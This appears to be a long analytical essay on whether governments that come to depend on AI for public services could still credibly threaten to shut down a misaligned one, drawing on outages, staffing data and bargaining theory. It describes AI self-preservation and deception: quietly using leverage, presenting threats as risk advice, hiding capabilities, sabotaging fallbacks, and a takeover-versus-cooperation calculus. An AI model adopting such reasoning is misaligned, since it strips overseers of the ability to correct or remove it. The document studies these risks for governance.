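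The state auditor reported in September 2026 that a contractor had passed the battery work through another company to two unlicensed firms, which did not switch off the power to the battery rack (The Korea Times, 2026, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*). Five months before the fire, an official at the centre had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. The auditor put the damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, almost six times the centre's own estimate. It also found that lax backup and recovery arrangements had made the damage worse (김, 2026, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*).

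The fire stopped the system through which doctors and laboratories report infectious diseases. The disease control agency took reports of the most dangerous diseases by telephone from the first hours. Within a day, it had also set up crude online forms for the less urgent ones on a commercial site that did not depend on Daejeon. Local health centres used the forms to enter 3,913 cases from the main groups of disease before the official system returned on 28 October. The complete records later showed 4,098, and late laboratory confirmations probably explain part of the gap.

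The fire at the Daejeon data centre was a harsher test than most withdrawals of an AI would be. It shut down hundreds of systems that nobody wanted to stop, whereas ministers could remove an AI from one service and leave the data centre running. Recovery will stay weak for some time, because the government plans to have standby arrangements for 97 major systems only by 2028, according to *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (한, 2026).

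### Aadhaar and UPI in India

India runs shared identity and payment systems on a much larger scale. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number that more than 1.3 billion people hold, with their fingerprints and iris scans on file. To check someone's identity, a ration shop or bank sends the number and a fingerprint or one-time code to a central database, which returns a yes or a no. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money between bank accounts by phone. It carried more than 18 billion payments in March 2025, or nearly 7,000 a second.

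On 12 April 2025, UPI payments failed across India for several hours, the third such disruption in under three weeks. The operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, traced the problem to banks flooding the system with repeated queries about the status of earlier payments. The disruption also affected customers of other banks, because all the banks used the same central system.

Clerks could not process 7,000 payments a second, so running this layer by hand is impossible at this scale. But shoppers could still pay with cash or a bank card during the outage. A UPI outage also need not stop Aadhaar checks, which run on a separate database. Welfare does connect identity and payments, because the government can send a benefit to whichever bank account a person has linked to their Aadhaar number. A fault in those links could delay benefits even while shoppers were paying by phone as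 usual.

### Designs that keep services separable

A country with several identity providers can suspend one and let people log in with another. Estonia has moved toward this with two alternatives to its ID card. By the end of 2017, mobile-ID had 160,000 users and Smart-ID, an app that banks had promoted, had 140,000. But the three systems were not fully independent, because one company, SK ID Solutions, provided the certificates for all of them and its failure could have disabled them all. Activating mobile-ID also required either a valid card or a visit to a police service point, so people who waited until their card was suspended could not set it up from home.

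Offline identity checks don't depend on a central database. An Aadhaar holder can show a digitally signed code, and a clerk's device can verify it without contacting anyone. But the device may not have a record of a cancellation made that morning. This hardly matters for a library card, but a hospital would want to know at once that a dismissed surgeon had lost access.

Offline payments involve a similar compromise. Two phones without a connection cannot check whether the payer has already spent the same money elsewhere. India's central bank, which has allowed offline payments since 2022, therefore caps them at small amounts, enough for bread and a bus fare but not for rent. Cash has no such cap and works in a power cut, but it still depends indirectly on other systems. Cash machines need a network, and a post office that pays pensions in notes needs a list of pensioners. A ministry that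 prints the list every month removes that last dependency at almost no cost.

Concentration has advantages besides saving money. One issuer was able to renew 354,000 Estonian cards remotely because it controlled all of them. With a dozen issuers, some would probably have been slow and others might have been unable to renew cards remotely. Every extra provider also gives thieves another place to obtain a false identity. The best compromise is probably one main system and at least one alternative that people already use, run by a different organisation with its own certificates.

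### Using a layer and operating it

An AI that uses a shared layer can lose its access, much as a clerk can lose a login. If it assesses benefit claims and sends approved payments to the clearing house, the people who run the identity system can stop its payments by suspending its certificate, without stopping anyone else's. The AI may still be indispensable to benefits if no substitute is ready, but it has no hold over clinics or tax refunds. In this arrangement the shared layer helps the government, because it can cut the AI off from one place. *국가정보자원관리원, 재해복구시스템 구축 본격화…AI 정부 서비스 중단 막는다* (김, 2026) reports that South Korea's interior ministry has presented its new recovery systems as a way to keep AI government services running. Those services would depend on the government data centre, as other public services did in 2025.

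An AI that operates the layer has far more leverage. If it decides which certificates are valid or which payments clear, every service depends on it, and shutting it down would cause harm by disrupting them all. Premise 3 then holds until another operator can take over. A misaligned operator could also suspend the certificates of the engineers who came to replace it. Estonia's remedy would be little use against such an operator, because people would be renewing their certificates through the system that ministers were trying to remove.

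Governments have little reason to give an AI this role, because ordinary software already does the work well. Checking a signature is arithmetic, and clearing payments is mostly sorting and adding. AI is more likely to enter as an adviser, such as by screening payments for fraud. Ministers can switch off such a model and accept more fraud for a while, as long as payments go through unless the model flags them. But if every payment needs the model's approval, switching it off stops all payments, so the model in effect operates the layer.

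Emirati ministries will get their AI models through a common platform, which could tie their services together as a shared identity or payment system does. If every ministry came to rely on the same model, withdrawing it would disrupt them all at once, even those with no database or payment system in common. If the platform offered several models, one could be withdrawn without disrupting every ministry, provided each had already tried a second model on its own work.

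## When a threat to shut down is believable

Ministers can use shutdown in two ways. They can switch an AI off to stop harm it is doing now, or use the prospect of a shutdown to deter misconduct it has not yet committed. When they only want to stop the harm, the AI's expectations don't matter. They compare the costs in premise 4, and an order that takes the system by surprise works at least as well as one it saw coming. Deterrence needs premise 5 too, because the prospect of shutdown can change the AI's behaviour only if the AI predicts that ministers would go through with it. (The AI must also act to avoid being shut down, which is a separate question.)

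Every shutdown that stops harm imposes a loss of C on the public, but a threat that deters the harm imposes none, because nobody has to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) makes the general point that a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, whereas a promise has to be kept when it works. A government may therefore be tempted to threaten a shutdown that it could not bear to order. If the AI misbehaves anyway, the government must either order the shutdown or back down.

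### Working backwards from the decision

Schelling defines a threat as a statement that the speaker will do something they would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls the statement a warning. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

One can judge whether a threat is credible by working backwards from the last decision. If the AI has already steered contracts to its suppliers and the auditors have reported it, ministers must choose between a shutdown and more misconduct. They will pick whichever looks less bad, whatever they threatened earlier. The AI can work this out before it steers any contracts, and if it concludes that ministers would back down, it has no reason to heed the threat. Game theorists call a plan "subgame perfect"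 if everyone would still want to follow their part of it at every point the game could reach. A plan to shut down a cheating AI fails this test if ministers would rather keep the AI running once it has cheated.

Ministers who compare expected harms will shut the AI down if p × H (the probability that it is misaligned times the harm it would then do) is greater than C, the expected harm from shutting it down. In the invented example of dispatch, payments and licensing, C was 60. If H is 100 and p is 0.4, the expected harm from leaving the AI on is 40, less than C, so the threat to shut it down is empty. The threat becomes credible when p rises above 0.6, and is then what Schelling calls a warning.

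Deterrence depends on the value of p that ministers would hold after the misconduct. Suppose p is 0.4 today, and a crooked contract would leave records that raised it to 0.7. The AI should expect a shutdown if it awards that contract, because 70 is more than 60. If it could hide enough of the deal to keep p at 0.5, it could expect to survive. Ministers in this position can deter only conspicuous misconduct, so better auditing would make the threat stronger even if the cost of a shutdown stayed the same.

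### How much suspicion leverage can buy

If the country depends more heavily on the AI and C rises to 80, the threshold rises to 0.8. Evidence that put p at 0.7 would have justified a shutdown before, but no longer does.

| Cost of shutdown (C) | Threshold for p when H is 100 | Harm tolerated when misalignment is certain | Harm tolerated when p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 60 | 120 |
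| 80 | 0.8 | 80 | 160 |
| 120 | none | 120 | 240 |

Leverage therefore determines how much suspicion ministers will tolerate, but it doesn't make the AI immune to shutdown. If C is 120, no amount of evidence could justify a shutdown over a harm of 100, but a shutdown would be justified if the AI were certain to do a harm of 130.

H also depends on how far ahead ministers look. Suppose the AI is certainly misaligned and its misconduct does the public one unit of harm a day. That adds up to 30 over the next month, half the harm a shutdown would cause, but 365 over a year. A minister facing an election in four weeks might leave the system running when one with four years left in office would stop it.

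Ministers may also be tempted to delay for a bad reason. Each day, they compare a loss of one unit from waiting another day with a loss of 60 from a shutdown. But if they will have to take the 60-unit loss eventually, each day of waiting adds to the total. Waiting makes sense if C is falling because substitutes are getting ready, or if auditors are about to learn something that could change the decision.

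Real ministers would probably need more evidence than the formula requires. If they order a shutdown, people may die that night and everyone will know who gave the order. The harm from a corrupt AI is spread over many people, and ministers can blame it on the AI.

### Making an empty threat credible

A threat can work even when C is high. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that how badly a deterrent threat would hurt the person making it need not matter much, as long as the other side believes it. But ministers would have difficulty convincing the AI that they would accept a loss of 60 to prevent an expected loss of 40.

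Ministers could make the threat believable by ensuring that backing down would hurt them. Suppose they stake their careers on a public pledge, and breaking it would hurt them as much as 25 units of public harm. They will now order a shutdown if p × H plus 25 is greater than 60, which lowers the threshold for p from 0.6 to 0.35. The threat is then credible at a p of 0.4, but if it fails, they will carry out a shutdown that is expected to do the public 20 units more harm than it prevents.

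Schelling also describes handing the decision to someone who would want to carry out the threat. A law could let a court order the shutdown and require it to consider only whether the AI had broken the rules. The court would then have no reason to consider the effect on ambulance services. This works only as long as parliament keeps the law in place, so an AI that expected a hasty repeal would not be deterred.

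Speeches are a weak way to show resolve. The political scientist Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a state gains by seeming willing to fight whether or not it is, so its rivals learn little from its words. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, and three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

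Fearon argues that, to be believed, a signal must be costly enough that a less determined state might not send it. His examples include mobilising troops and building weapons. The equivalent for an ambulance service would be hiring and training dispatchers. Unlike a pledge, this would also lower C, making a shutdown less harmful.

Revealing a fallback can also weaken it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its claims, and revealing its plan of attack could have spoiled it. A government with a secret way of paying pensions faces the same choice. If the AI knows about the fallback, the threat of shutdown is more credible, but a misaligned AI could try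 to sabotage the fallback. Fallbacks deter best when they still work even if the AI knows all about them, as clerks with telephones and a paper list would.

### Catastrophic harm and open threats

One objection to the whole argument is that no interruption of public services could outweigh a catastrophe. If H were 100,000 on the same scale, the threshold for p would be 0.0006, or about one chance in 1,700. The objection is right, so this kind of leverage can protect an AI only when the harm is slow, doubtful or disputed.

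Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but in this example a minister should order a shutdown at the higher figure and not at the lower one. Disagreement among ministers can also keep the AI running. If H is 100 again, and one of three ministers puts p at 0.9 while the other two put it at 0.5, their average of 0.63 is high enough to justify a shutdown. But if each votes on their own estimate, the AI stays on by two votes to one.

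An AI that openly threatened to stop the ambulances would weaken its own position, because an ultimatum is strong evidence of misalignment. If the threat raised p from 0.4 to 0.9, ministers would expect a harm of 90 from leaving the AI running, compared with 60 from losing its services. The harm added by a shutdown would probably also fall, because keeping the AI is worthwhile only if it goes on providing the services. If ministers thought there was an even chance that it would cut off all the services anyway, they would already expect a harm of 30, and a shutdown would add only another 30.

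The AI would therefore do better not to mention its leverage, or to present it as advice. For example, it could write in a routine risk assessment that a shutdown would leave the country without ambulance dispatch for three days. An aligned system would write the same thing if it were true, so ministers would learn nothing about p from the assessment, though it would remind them of C.

### Threatening a risk of shutdown

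A government that cannot credibly threaten a certain shutdown might be able to threaten a chance of one. Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until a fatal crash is a real possibility, and says he will slow down when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker might not believe a threat to drive off the road, but by speeding the driver can impose a risk on both of them without choosing to crash.

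Even a small chance of shutdown can be enough to deter an AI from cheating. Suppose that, by the AI's own measure, it would gain 10 from a crooked contract and lose 90 from a shutdown. At a 10 percent risk of shutdown, the expected gain from cheating (0.9 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 90), so any higher risk should deter it. If the government sets the risk at 12 percent and the AI cheats anyway, the expected harm from interrupted services is 7.2 units, compared with 60 for a certain shutdown.

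But the risk has to be real. If ministers hold a lottery after the misconduct and can ignore the result, they will ignore it whenever p is below 0.6, and the true chance of a shutdown is zero. Schelling's solution is the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. He was thinking of nuclear powers fighting a limited war. Neither side would choose an all-out war, but both know that false alarms and errors of judgement could start one. He compares Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each of which has some chance of setting off the larger war.

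For an AI administration, the uncertainty could come from an independent regulator or a divided parliament. Ministers would refer the case without knowing how it would end. If the AI survived, the threat would still apply the next time it cheated. If each case carried a 12 percent chance of shutdown, an AI that cheated five times would have about a 47 percent chance of being shut down.

When the gamble goes wrong, the public suffers the full loss of 60, and the regulator may have misjudged an innocent system. Schelling also allows for this kind of accident, since the driver might crash before the hitchhiker has time to throw the gun away. The method suits a government that can survive a shutdown but would much prefer to avoid one. If losing the services would be ruinous, even a 12 percent chance may be too high.

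### What each side gets if the bargain fails

Bargaining theory gives another way to describe leverage. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it would get if the two failed to reach a deal. Neither will accept less than that, so a side with a poor disagreement point can end up accepting a poor deal. The two sides can in effect strike a bargain without holding talks, as when an AI limits its misconduct to what ministers will tolerate and the ministers tolerate it.

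*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes the disagreement point, which is how well off each side would be after a break, from the no-interaction baseline, which is how well off each would be if the other had never existed. The difference matters a great deal for public services. If a country has replaced its pension clerks with an AI, breaking with the AI won't bring the clerks back, and for a time the country will be worse off than it was before the AI came. The two sides can therefore reach a peaceful deal that both prefer to a break but that leaves people worse off than if the AI had never arrived.

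In Mohseni's model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People's welfare rises with their share. The AI's output depends on its own share, but falls to a fraction θ of its full level if people get too little to supply the labour and maintain the infrastructure it relies on. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them. A separate number measures how much the AI cares about human welfare.

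The first theorem covers an AI that cares only about its output. Cooperation can make both sides better off if and only if θ is less than 1 minus the share of resources that people must receive. That share must be large enough to make people as well off as they were before AI and to keep the AI fully productive. The AI will never give up more than a fraction 1 − θ of the resources, because human cooperation supplies only that fraction of its output.

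Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. Under the model's welfare formula, people then need a fifth of the resources to match their old standard of living. An AI that could produce 70 percent of its output alone would give up to 30 percent of the resources to people, which is enough as long as a fifth also keeps the AI productive. An AI that could produce 90 percent alone would give up at most 10 percent, which is too little. The AI's capability doesn't affect this result, because greater capability raises what it gets alone and what it gets with people in the same proportion.

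Another part of the theorem adds the cost that people could impose on the AI if the bargain failed. People stay above their old standard of living only if this cost and the AI's dependence on them together exceed the share they need. A shutdown is one such cost, but it gives people leverage only if they would go through with it.

The model is mainly about AI's dependence on people, while the argument about public services concerns people's dependence on AI. The model represents the latter as the welfare people would lose if the bargain failed. Mohseni also finds that as this loss grows, the share people get in the bargain never rises and may fall. An AI administration that had replaced every clerk could therefore get better terms without becoming any more capable.

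These results depend on Mohseni's assumption that more capable AI will need people less and be harder for them to hurt. Most of the results also treat all AI systems as one party. A government that buys from several suppliers could be in a stronger position. Mohseni shows that when AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its disagreement payoff. The same reasoning should apply to AI vendors. If two dispatch systems were interchangeable and both ready to run, neither would have much leverage over the ambulance service.

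### Promises from the side whose power is growing

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon, and later Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), ask why the sides sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is that a side whose power is growing cannot believably promise to keep to today's terms.

Suppose two states are dividing the income from a territory, worth 1 a year for ten years. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the income. Each can therefore expect 0.4 a year from fighting, less than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. Now suppose one state will have a 90 percent chance of winning from next year onwards. It could then expect 0.72 a year from fighting and would accept nothing less, which leaves at most 0.28 for its rival. If the rival fights now, it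 can expect a total of 4 over the ten years. The best peace it can count on gives it all the income this year and 0.28 in each of the next nine, a total of 3.52, so it fights. Both would have done better with an equal split for all ten years, but the growing state would have broken that deal once it was strong enough.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power cause these bargains to fail. If the growing state's chances were instead going to rise only to 60 percent, its rival could get up to 5.68 from a peaceful settlement and would have no reason to attack.

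A government that depends on its AI more each year is the side in decline. Suppose it knows that the AI is misaligned, that this year's misconduct will do 50 units of harm, and that a shutdown would do 60. Looking only at this year, ministers would leave the AI on. But if C, the harm from a shutdown, rises to 80 next year, the AI will be able to do nearly 80 units of harm before they would stop it. Tolerating it could then do almost 130 units of harm over two years, so ministers should shut it down now. A promise to stay at 50 would not help, because next year the AI would have no reason to keep it. Growing dependence can therefore be a reason to shut an AI down early, while premise 4 seems to hold.

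Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation of war is incomplete because it leaves out how fighting solves the problem of broken promises. It is clearer how a shutdown would solve it, since an AI that is permanently shut down cannot break a promise. But if ministers replaced it with a copy of the same model, their dependence would start to grow again.

The pressure can also fall on the AI. If ministers are training staff and C is falling, the AI is losing power and has a reason to use its leverage while it still can. The government is safest if it can build substitutes quickly, or before the AI has much leverage.

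Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people. He expects sudden jumps in AI capabilities to make promises hard to trust. He also points out that some bargains change the balance of power, as when two countries bargain over strategic high ground such as the Golan Heights. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. Likewise, a minister who agrees to close a backup dispatch centre saves its running costs but raises C in every later dispute with the AI.

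Goldstein's other main worry is that the two sides will misjudge each other's strength. For public services, they could easily disagree about C, since nobody knows how much harm a shutdown would do until someone tries it. If the AI thinks C is 80 and ministers think it is 50, the AI may risk 65 units of misconduct, believing it is safe, and ministers will shut it down. Goldstein is writing about violent conflict, but an AI administration would not need to be able to fight, because its leverage would come from the harm that follows when ministers remove it.

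In Mohseni's model, people can also halt the move to more independent AI after one period, or let it continue and accept whatever bargain they can get later. They halt if the later bargain would leave them worse off. Sometimes halting leaves both sides worse off than a fixed promise about later shares would have. Such a promise is most likely to work if people secure it while they still have leverage.

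Halting at the right time also requires people to know how capable the AI is. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned one may hide its abilities to keep running. This happens when highly capable AIs are not too common and the expected benefit of hiding outweighs its disadvantages. So concealment is not evidence of misalignment. A rule that withdrew any AI once a service depended on it too heavily could similarly give the AI a reason to understate that dependence.

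### The confrontation game

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to keep risking shutdown. In the model, the AI earns the same reward in every period while it runs. If it cooperates, people switch it off with a fixed probability in each period. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time loss and is then safe from shutdown forever, because the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds.

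Suppose an AI values a reward in the next period at 99 percent of the same reward now, and faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods of reward to it, and a takeover is worth 99 before subtracting the losses from carrying it out. The AI gains from a takeover if those losses are less than 48.75 periods of reward. An aligned AI would never attempt one, because its own values would make the losses enormous.

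Saklakov then adds a choice for people, who can trust the AI or pre-empt it by shutting it down. If the AI would lose by confrontation, trust and cooperation can last. If it would gain or break even, there is no stable peace, because people expect a betrayal and strike first. This conclusion assumes that a pre-emptive shutdown leaves people moderately well off. Heavy dependence could make that false. Suppose a takeover would cost people 100. They would pre-empt it if a shutdown cost 60, but at 120 they would do better to leave the AI running, even if they knew what it was planning. Peace would still fail, but only the AI would act. (If a takeover meant extinction, no realistic shutdown cost would be high enough for this.)

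Dependence also reduces what the AI would gain from a takeover. Saklakov treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, but ministers who need the AI are less likely to switch it off. If the risk fell from 1 percent per period to 0.1 percent, cooperation would be worth about 91 periods of reward, and the AI would gain from a takeover only if carrying it out used up less than about 8 periods of reward. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would be worse off seizing control even if doing so used up no reward. An AI that ministers cannot do without may therefore have little reason to rebel, and could go on misusing its position for years while it keeps the ambulances running.

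## Dependence that builds up without anyone intending it

Dependence can grow by drift because ordinary decisions that save money or shorten a queue also lengthen the time to replace the AI.

An imaginary benefits office has 100 clerks, who each decide ten claims a day. It buys an AI that decides claims well and keeps 20 clerks for unusual cases. If the AI stopped the next morning, those 20 could decide only 200 of the day's 1,000 claims, and the office would have to find 80 more clerks to decide the rest.

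### Staff leave

Recent American experience gives some idea of how long that takes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major federal agencies in 2025, while the agencies hired about 127,000. The total workforce fell by more than 11 percent. Presidential directives caused these cuts, so the figures are not evidence that automation pushes people out. They are more useful as evidence of what happens when an agency reverses a decision.

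The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lost 28 percent of its staff in 2025 and began hiring again that August, with approval for about 5,400 people. *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (Chen, 2026) reports that by 1 January the agency had filled 66 percent of the 3,500 posts for answering taxpayers' letters but only 3 percent of the 1,900 for processing returns. The IRS then moved about 1,200 computing and personnel staff into taxpayer services against their will, and hundreds of them failed their first certification exams. The IRS still had thousands of experienced people who could teach newcomers, but an office that had run on AI for ten years might have hardly any.

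Even so, the 2026 filing season went fairly well. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns. *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes the agency's internal watchdog, Erin Collins, as saying it had "performed better than expected in most respects". Chen gives much of the credit to decades of improvement in electronic filing. Service got worse for people who needed to speak to someone. Their average wait rose from eight minutes to 14, and the share of calls that staff answered fell from 70 to 56 percent. Most taxpayers hardly noticed the missing staff because the software was still running. For the same reason, an agency could lose its human fallback without anyone complaining.

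Few of the people who left the government have been replaced. Agencies refilled 20,600 of the posts vacated under the deferred resignation programmes, which paid staff for a time after they agreed to leave (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The government's personnel office disputed the analysis behind that figure and said the analysis also showed that about 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced.

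Staff cuts can also remove the people who understand the AI. FedScoop reports that the IRS's list of AI uses grew from 10 in 2022 to 129, while its research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones.

### Staff lose practice

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After AI was introduced, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared the examinations done on days without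 AI to those from the three months before its introduction.

Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

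This was not a controlled experiment, and the centres were also busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more people off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations, nearly twice as many as in the first period. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had once found without it. Lost skill might explain that too, but so might a change in the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

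A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a shutdown because it took the AI away completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
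|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since they were still using the AI on other days. But some of the less experienced Norwegians did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

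In both countries the doctors still did the examinations themselves while the AI pointed things out. Each Norwegian doctor used it for between 69 and 312 examinations. A clerk whose AI decides every claim gets no practice, perhaps for years. It is reasonable to expect her to lose more skill than the doctors did, but neither study measured this. A clerk who has lost a fifth of her skill is still far more useful in a crisis than no clerk, so staff departures probably matter more than the lack of practice.

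Skills can also start to disappear before an AI arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, employers have less reason to train anyone for it and students have less reason to learn it. An ambulance service that expects an AI dispatcher in three years might close its training course this year.

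### Rules and records come to suit the AI

When clerks decided claims for a disability benefit, the rules had to be short enough for them to learn. An AI can apply 4,000 pages of rules as easily as 40, so legislators have less reason to refuse another exception. The office might also replace its claim form with a recorded conversation, and its written reasons for each decision with a score. After five years, a claimant's file might contain six hours of audio and a score of 0.82, which a clerk who had to renew the award by hand would not know how to interpret.

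Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems that draft and interpret legislation could make the law too complex for people to deal with unaided. This is a prediction, and the evidence from real agencies is much more modest. GAO found that the IRS's inventory of AI applications left out some of the agency's uses of AI. Officials who relied on that inventory to plan a shutdown would have missed some of the work that would stop.

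Managers can prevent much of this. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that unaccountable AI in government results from design decisions, and that staff who work with an AI should be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. If the benefits office made its AI record the facts and the reason for each award in plain sentences, a clerk could take over the file.

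### Caseloads grow

Faster service attracts more work. People who wouldn't spend a morning on a form may apply if it takes two minutes, and a legislature may add new benefits because the office can handle them. If claims at the imaginary office rose from 1,000 a day to 3,000, rehiring all its former clerks would no longer be enough to handle them.

| Situation | Claims a day | Claims per clerk | Clerks needed |
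|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Caseload triples | 3,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Clerks also work a fifth more slowly | 3,000 | 8 | 375 |

The office has 20 clerks left. In the last row they could decide 160 claims a day, about one in 19.

The Polish centres show how quickly work can expand when there is a waiting list, although they had room because screening was suspended. The evidence on AI in public offices is thinner. The IRS counted 25 million sessions with chatbots or voice bots in the 2025 filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026), while its staff answered about 9 million calls, according to GAO. These figures do not show that the bots created any of the demand. Many of those users might otherwise have read a web page, and some probably phoned as well.

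The public would also lose less in a shutdown than a larger caseload suggests. The office could decide the most urgent claims first while the others wait. If the extra 2,000 claims came from people who had never bothered to apply before, a delay would leave many of them roughly where they were before the AI came. The delay would be much worse for anyone who had since given up other income because the benefit was reliable.

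### Budgets count the savings

At $50,000 a clerk, cutting 80 posts saves the office $4 million a year before it pays for the AI. The finance ministry will want that money, and once the ministry has spent it on hospitals, the office cannot simply hire its clerks back. The 375 clerks in the last row would cost $18.75 million a year, compared with an original wage bill of $5 million.

Proposed cuts to American budgets have followed staff cuts in this way, though not because of AI. MarketBeat's *Trump's budget bill could complicate 2026 tax filing season after IRS cuts*, an Associated Press story, reports that the IRS had already lost 26 percent of its workforce when a Republican budget proposed cutting its funding by 20 percent. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting about 140,000 staff, or 6 percent, across the government, but the actual reduction had reached nearly 10 percent by November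 2025, according to CBPP's *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*.

Reported AI savings can overstate how much an agency depends on AI. The General Services Administration, which wants to automate a million hours of work a year, reports that it has already saved about 900,000. Only about 400,000 of those came from automation, and the rest came from employees who pointed out processes the agency could improve, according to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours*. If the agency drops a pointless form, nobody will have to start filling it in again when the AI is shut down. But people might have to take back the 400,000 automated hours, which equal roughly 200 full-time jobs.

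### Why a supplier is harder to replace after the contract

Economists call an investment relationship-specific if it is useful only with one partner. A government that buys an AI system makes many such investments. It connects its databases to the supplier's software, trains staff to use that software and rewrites procedures around its quirks. Before signing the contract, the government can choose among several suppliers, but afterwards it would lose these investments if it switched.

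Suppose suppliers A and B both offer an AI for $10 million a year. The office picks A on a three-year contract and spends $6 million fitting its systems to A's product. When the contract ends, B still charges $30 million for three years, but switching would cost another $6 million. A can therefore charge up to $36 million, or $12 million a year, without losing the office. If the office has also spent $3 million on features that only A supports, and would have to pay for them again with B, A can charge up to $13 million a year.

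Economists call this the hold-up problem. Competition before the contract partly solves it, because suppliers that expect to overcharge later will bid low to win the customer, and the early discount can make up for the later price. The discount helps much less if the government is worried about a misaligned AI. If the price stayed at $10 million, the office would put up with service that was $9 million worse over three years before switching, and a discount in the first year would not undo the harm to claimants. Money also would not remove the delay if connecting B's system took nine months.

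Schmitz and Bryson point to a different imbalance, where a product is vital to a government but worth little to its supplier. The supplier might then neglect the product's security, drop it or go bankrupt. They warn that an AI on which a government depends could become "a potential tool of blackmail or ransom". The company or a hacker can hold that kind of leverage even if the AI has no aims of its own.

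### Electricity, banking software and one AI among many

Deep dependence is normal, and most of it gives nobody leverage over the government. A modern hospital cannot run for long without electricity, yet the power company can retire an old generator without closing the hospital, because other generators feed the same grid. Banks depend on the software that keeps their accounts, but they do replace it, usually by running the new system beside the old one and moving customers across in batches. This is slow and expensive and sometimes goes wrong, but it means a bank that needs software does not have to keep a particular program.

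The same distinction applies to AI. The benefits office may be unable to decide 3,000 claims a day without some AI, but ministers who distrust its present model need only another that can do the job. If one is available, the loss of clerks and the larger caseload matter much less. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, expect swapping one AI for another to be far simpler than replacing tens of thousands of officials. If they are right, automation could make it easier for a government to change how it works.

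This is a strong objection to the idea that drift alone makes an AI indispensable, but it holds only if ministers have a second model they can trust. If both models came from the same company, or had learned the same bad habit from similar training, a swap might change nothing. The second model would also need the connections and readable records that the office had stopped maintaining. And a misaligned AI, unlike an old generator, might try to prevent the swap.

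### When the state no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with whether a government would still have reason to listen to people who wanted its AI removed than with whether it could remove the AI. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A state that badly neglects its people may lose revenue or face a revolt, and its own soldiers may refuse to put the revolt down.

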